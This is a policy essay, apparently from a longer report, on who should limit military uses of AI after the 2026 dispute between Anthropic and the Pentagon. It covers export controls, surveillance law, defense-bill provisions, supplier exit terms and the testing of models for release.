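In both older cases, much depended on foreign availability, the export-control term for whether buyers can get an equivalent product elsewhere. If they can, a control reduces sales without denying an adversary very much. Anyone with the right training could write strong encryption from published mathematics, but training a frontier model also takes enormous computing power, so a control on AI can deny an adversary more at first. How long it does so depends on the gap between the controlled model and the best one available elsewhere. DeepSeek put that gap at three to six months for its own work.

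Other American developers could fill much of the gap that Anthropic left. Agencies replaced Claude with OpenAI's models, and GPT-5.5 remained available to foreigners throughout the June controls. When the government excludes a single company over its contract terms, such substitution protects the American industry as a whole, though not the company. It is less help to foreign customers worried about export controls, because the same official can impose them on OpenAI or Google too. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Gordon that companies and governments would explore models from outside the United States until the criteria were clearer. His point was supported two weeks after the shutdown, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

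The controls lasted only 18 days, which is a strong reason to doubt the most alarming predictions. Encryption companies faced restrictions for much of a decade and satellite makers for 15 years, and even then the measured losses were smaller than the industries claimed. It would be surprising if 18 days had done comparable damage. But even a short control can change how risky customers think it is to rely on American AI. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI over time. That effect would appear in purchasing decisions over several years, so it is too early to find it in figures from 2026.

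A government that never gave up export sales for security would be negligent. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the June order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, and rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Warner's account of the classified systems is also a reason to take the danger seriously. But the cybersecurity experts who asked the government to lift the order wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If they were right, comparable tools were already readily available from foreign sources in June, and the order mostly took a tool away from defenders.

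A short control can still make sense when rivals are only months behind, because defenders can use the time to repair their systems. A permanent control would gain no more time but would keep reducing the developer's sales. The June 12 letter had no end date, so a bank in Tokyo or a software company in Bengaluru had to plan as if the control were permanent. An order that expired after 30 days unless officials renewed it, with published conditions for lifting it early, would have given the government as much time to test Fable 5 and foreign customers much less reason to look for another supplier.

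## Who should set the limits on use: governments or developers

A government can be within its rights to impose a restriction that damages its country's AI industry, so the size of the losses does not settle who should decide what a model may do. A developer can also be right about its own model without having any authority over an army.

### The case for public authority

In a democracy, the officials who order soldiers to kill and die answer to voters, while Anthropic's executives answer to its directors. If one of the company's limits led to deaths in battle, voters could not remove the people who wrote it. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company that benefits from being part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". His institute, AFPI, calls this a "private permission structure".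 Michael went further in March, writing that Judge Lin's first ruling "seeks to upend" the president's role as commander in chief, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*.

The president commands the armed forces but not the companies that supply them, so authority over how the military fights does not include a right to any particular company's product. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in the 1952 steel seizure case that the Constitution had not made the president commander in chief of the country's industries.

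This reply does not answer Thayer's narrower objection, which concerns what a company may demand once an army relies on it. Anthropic can answer that its two limits were there from the start. In its complaint, excerpted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, the company stresses that the Pentagon had previously agreed to the same conditions. A buyer that signed the terms cannot fairly claim to be surprised by them. But this defense would not cover a limit that a supplier added, or began to interpret more strictly, after the customer had come to depend on the supplier.

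Appealing to the will of voters also supports Congress more than Hegseth. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and Congress never voted on the any-lawful-use clause. Abiri argues that legislatures, treaties and the public should govern the use of AI to pick bombing targets, and that it should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". The same reasoning applies to a single cabinet secretary. Hegseth could reply that Congress can forbid a military practice but has mostly left these decisions to the Pentagon.

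The remaining argument for public authority is about dependence. Wei and Shu point out that a supplier can influence an army without bad intentions. It may update a model in a way that changes its errors, or withhold information that would explain a refusal. Over time, officers may also stop asking for things the dominant model won't do. Rozenshtein replies that most vendor-hosted government software, including cloud storage, creates a similar dependence. He is right that the problem is old, but it is worse with AI because a model may refuse requests based on values its developer chose, which a storage service does not do.

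### The case for private limits

A company may decline work, and its refusal does the state little harm as long as another company will sell. But so few companies develop frontier models that all of them could refuse the same use. Their contracts would then work like a law that nobody had voted for, and the government would have a much better claim to compel one of them. In 2026 the Pentagon had other suppliers. Anthropic's right to refuse the Pentagon's terms becomes easier to defend as more of its rivals accept them.

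Engineers also know things about a model that its buyer does not, particularly where it fails. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to listen to them about autonomous weapons, but knowing about a defect justifies a warning more clearly than a ban. The Pentagon has its own knowledge, such as how a tired officer uses the software and how dangerous the alternative is. Engineering knowledge helps very little in deciding whether to allow mass surveillance, because the objection to it does not depend on the model making mistakes.

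The argument that law lags behind technology applies better to surveillance. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a D.C. Circuit filing by two civil liberties groups, describes the data that agencies already buy. By January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years, and its analysts needed only internal approval to search it. A company called X-Mode paid developers to put its code into their apps, including a popular Muslim prayer app, and sold the location data to military customers. The office that coordinates US intelligence has acknowledged that the government "would never have been permitted to compel billions of people" to carry tracking devices.

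In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it. An official could argue that Congress knows about these purchases and has left them legal, so a supplier that forbids the use of purchased data is overruling Congress. But the Senate's inaction is weak evidence of what Congress wants. Even if Congress had meant to leave the purchases legal, it had not considered what would happen once a model could read everything the agencies had bought.

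Defenders of private limits also object that the executive judges the legality of its own plans. Courts can correct its mistakes only when someone is able to bring a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. A supplier can refuse without such proof, but it may know as little as the plaintiffs did, since secret programs are usually hidden from suppliers too.

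### What the public wants

Both sides appeal to the public, but there is little evidence of what the public thinks about this question. Abiri cites a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles for an AI model. The public's principles overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

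Abiri concludes that public participation is feasible and that Anthropic ignored it when it wrote its 2026 constitution. The experiment supports the first claim but provides little evidence about the Pentagon dispute, because the participants chose principles for a general chatbot and nobody asked them whether a company or the government should have the last word on military use. A good poll would have separate questions about weapons and surveillance. It would also offer Congress and the courts as answers, alongside the Pentagon and the developer, so that someone who distrusts both Hegseth and Amodei could say so.

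### A supplier that objects during an operation

In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk refused, saying that agreeing would make his company complicit in a major act of war. Even if he was right to refuse, one businessman had decided whether an army could carry out an attack.

Governments have good reason to prevent suppliers from cutting off or restricting a system during an operation. The supplier knows less than the commander, and stopping may be more dangerous than finishing. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a provision in the annual defense bill that makes missile defense an "inherently governmental function", amid fears that contractors could shut off or restrict critical systems. A similar rule for AI could forbid a supplier to cut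 off a model or tighten its filters during a mission. The rule would constrain OpenAI more than Anthropic, because OpenAI controls its classifiers during use, while Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model.

A plainly criminal order is the difficult exception. Claude's constitution compares the model to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters", though Anthropic doesn't necessarily apply that document to its military models. The comparison is imperfect because a soldier sees the crowd and can defend the refusal at a court-martial, whereas a model has only the information its user gives it. It is safer to rely on people in the chain of command to refuse such orders. But that safeguard disappears once software is reliable enough to replace the soldiers, which is a better argument for limiting autonomous weapons than any current defect in Claude.

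### A government that reinterprets a surveillance law

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, let the FBI demand business records for terrorism investigations. In 2006 government lawyers persuaded a secret court that nearly all Americans' phone records were "relevant" to such investigations because analysts might need to search them later. The NSA collected the records in bulk. The public learned of this in 2013, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorized the bulk collection. Congress ended the program the next month.

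For most of those nine years, a contract permitting any lawful use would have allowed the program. A contract tied to the law as it stood at signing would not have prevented this, because the dispute was over what the law's wording meant. A supplier would have needed a limit that described the conduct itself, such as a ban on analyzing the phone records of people who are not under suspicion. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance also describes the conduct itself.

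Defenders of public authority can point out that more than a dozen judges approved the executive's program, but those judges heard only the government's side. The case supports giving the final decision to courts that hear opposing arguments, and it gives a supplier a reason not to treat a government lawyer's opinion as conclusive.

One company's refusal does little to stop government surveillance. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that the phone company Qwest had declined to give the NSA its customers' calling records without a court order, even though the agency suggested that Qwest might lose classified work. Other large phone companies cooperated, and in 2008 Congress granted immunity from lawsuits to companies that had helped with warrantless surveillance. Qwest's refusal at least protected its own customers, but an AI developer that refuses to analyze purchased data doesn't protect the people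 in it, because the government still has the data and can use another model.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a June 5 presidential memorandum told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Once the new version takes effect, any contract that requires only compliance with the department policy in force at the time will allow whatever that version allows.

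### A company whose limits serve its image

Abiri writes that corporate principles often last only "until they become inconvenient". His example is OpenAI, which announced personalized ads in January 2026 after its chief executive had described advertising as a last resort in 2024.

A developer could ban the use of its chatbot in autonomous weapons even though the chatbot is far too slow to guide one. The ban would please employees and customers without losing the company any business. An official who suspects that a limit is of this kind can check whether it has ever lost the company a sale, and whether the company could tell if a customer broke it. Anthropic's two limits clearly pass the first test but do badly on the second, while OpenAI's limits do badly on the first and pass the second.

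Whether a company enforces a ban matters more than why it adopted it. A ban adopted for publicity can still protect people if the company monitors compliance, but without monitoring even a sincere ban may protect nobody. The bigger problem with limits designed for publicity is that they leave out useful safeguards that attract little attention. A ban on killer robots is easy to explain, but good records of how a model selected its targets might save more lives without attracting any attention. These omissions are a good reason for legislators to write their own requirements, but they don't justify punishing the company.

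### When the developer wants to release a model the government thinks unsafe

The same arguments lead to different conclusions when the developer wants to go ahead and the government wants to stop it.

| Argument for private limits | When a developer refuses a use | When a developer insists on a release |
|---|---|---|
| A company may decline work | The buyer can go elsewhere | Does not apply, because outsiders bear the risk without having agreed to it |
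| Engineers know the model best | Their warning usually costs them a sale | Their reassurance earns them money |
| Law lags behind technology | A contract can fill the gap for a while | A temporary government power can fill it |
| Nobody should judge their own case | The executive would judge its own plans | The developer would judge its own product |

If someone supports Anthropic's refusal because the Pentagon should not be the sole judge of its own surveillance, they should also accept an outside check on Anthropic's releases, as Anthropic does. Someone who believes developers know best would have to support both the refusal and an unrestricted right to release. That position is consistent but much harder to defend.

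Yet the executive's power over releases could help it win disputes over use. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, argues that an official who can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions. Officials reviewing a model might first ask for safeguards against cyberweapons and later ask the company to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". He therefore prefers voluntary tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

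Voluntary testing avoids the leverage, but it can't stop a developer from refusing the tests or releasing a model that fails them. It would be better to separate the officials who judge releases from those who buy models. The June executive order does the opposite by giving the leading role to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. Loesel's preferred tester has a weaker version of the same problem, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls.

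### Statutes on weapons and surveillance

A statute answers the main objection to each side, because elected representatives set the limit and the executive cannot waive it just because it wants the use. Congress usually legislates on such matters through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes reporting requirements in recent versions, which keep Congress informed but do not prohibit any use. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. It must also notify Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive for a weapon and give its reasons in unclassified form.

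The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 goes further. Liang reports that the bill would require autonomous weapons to let people supervise them, stop them and take manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, as well as lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

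The phrase about human judgment comes from the existing directive, which does not require a person to approve each strike. The Senate committee's list of safeguards makes that standard stricter, but the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its bill would probably allow a weapon to choose its own targets under the supervision of an operator who could stop it.

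The Senate bill may matter more for surveillance. Bloomberg Law reports that it would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. A Pentagon analyst who used a model to profile several hundred thousand Americans from purchased location records would probably break the law, and an any-lawful-use clause would no longer permit that use. Liang cautions that the surveillance language is less specific than in rival Democratic bills, so much would depend on its exceptions.

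Several of those bills were still separate proposals when the committee acted, including the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* and the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, from U.S. Senators Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff, respectively.

| Bill | Main provision | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defense bill (S. 4784) | Safeguards for autonomous weapons, limits on domestic surveillance | Committee sent it to the full Senate in June |
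| House defense bill | In the committee's version, an order to the Pentagon to update its own policy | House passed its bill by mid-October |
| Kelly (S. 4682) | Human judgment in the use of force | Sent to committee on June 4, with substantial parts now in the Senate defense bill |
| Schiff (S. 4697) | Design and safety rules for autonomous weapons | Sent to committee on June 8 |
| Gillibrand | Ban on AI in nuclear targeting | Introduced on June 2, but the Senate committee left the ban out |

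The AI limits are more than a Democratic protest, because the Senate committee's Republican majority accepted them into its text. Wilbanks and Chappell nevertheless saw important gaps in the protection of civilians (*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, 2026). By mid-October, the House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

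A later House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated December 8 and also covers the State Department, water projects and forests. Few members are likely to vote against such a broad bill over a clause on AI, so the negotiators' choices matter more than the floor debate. The limits they negotiate will not bind the Pentagon until both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

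### Contracts with an orderly exit and models that can be replaced

Even a good statute would leave some disagreements between a supplier and the Pentagon. A standard contract could require each supplier to list its excluded uses before signing, describe them as conduct, and add no new ones during the contract. A supplier that wanted to leave would give notice, perhaps 180 days, the period the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude. During the notice period, the Pentagon could keep using its current version on the existing terms.

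The government would also use ordinary remedies when it wanted to leave. But a contract probably cannot stop an official from using a power Congress has granted. Under the D.C. Circuit's broad definition of manipulation, a supplier that exercised its right to leave could still face exclusion. Congress could fix this by stating that openly refusing a contract term is not, by itself, a supply-chain risk.

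A supplier's orderly exit is useful to the government only if it has a replacement. Wei and Shu propose placing government-owned software between the models and the officers who use them. It would convert every model's answers into a common format, choose which model handles a task, apply the government's own rules and keep the logs. If a supplier withdrew, the software would switch to another model or to a simpler backup. Wei and Shu suggest testing each system by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy. The presidential memorandum of June 5 similarly gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its purchasing so that it could quickly adopt models from several vendors.

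Wei and Shu's design would largely solve the problem of a private veto, but keeping a second model ready costs money, because each model fails in different ways and needs its own trials. The design would also do nothing for people under surveillance, because if one model refused to build the profiles, the software could send the request to a more permissive one. It would add a safeguard that the Pentagon's present policy lacks by requiring a designated person or institution to approve any attack, so that no model's output could trigger one directly. If the Pentagon adopted the whole design, it would come close to making Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons its own rule.

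### Independent testing and published release criteria

Testing could let a buyer check a developer's claim that its model is unreliable, but it takes many trials. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that a system picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts, they would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake, or about 4,700 if there is one mistake. Each new version of the model would need new trials, and developers release several versions a year.

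The Pentagon is not ready for testing on this scale. The Senate bill would give much of the work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, but Liang reports that the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Under last year's defense act, the Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish a standard method for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to apply it to major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the act counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A targeting model with 50 expert users could therefore escape assessment, even though its errors would be far more serious than those of an office chatbot.

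In disputes over release, testers also need a standard that both sides know in advance. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were already attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" in August. The government could publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review and the resistance to jailbreaks it expects. This would also limit the leverage that worries Loesel, because an official who wanted to add a political condition would have to publish it.
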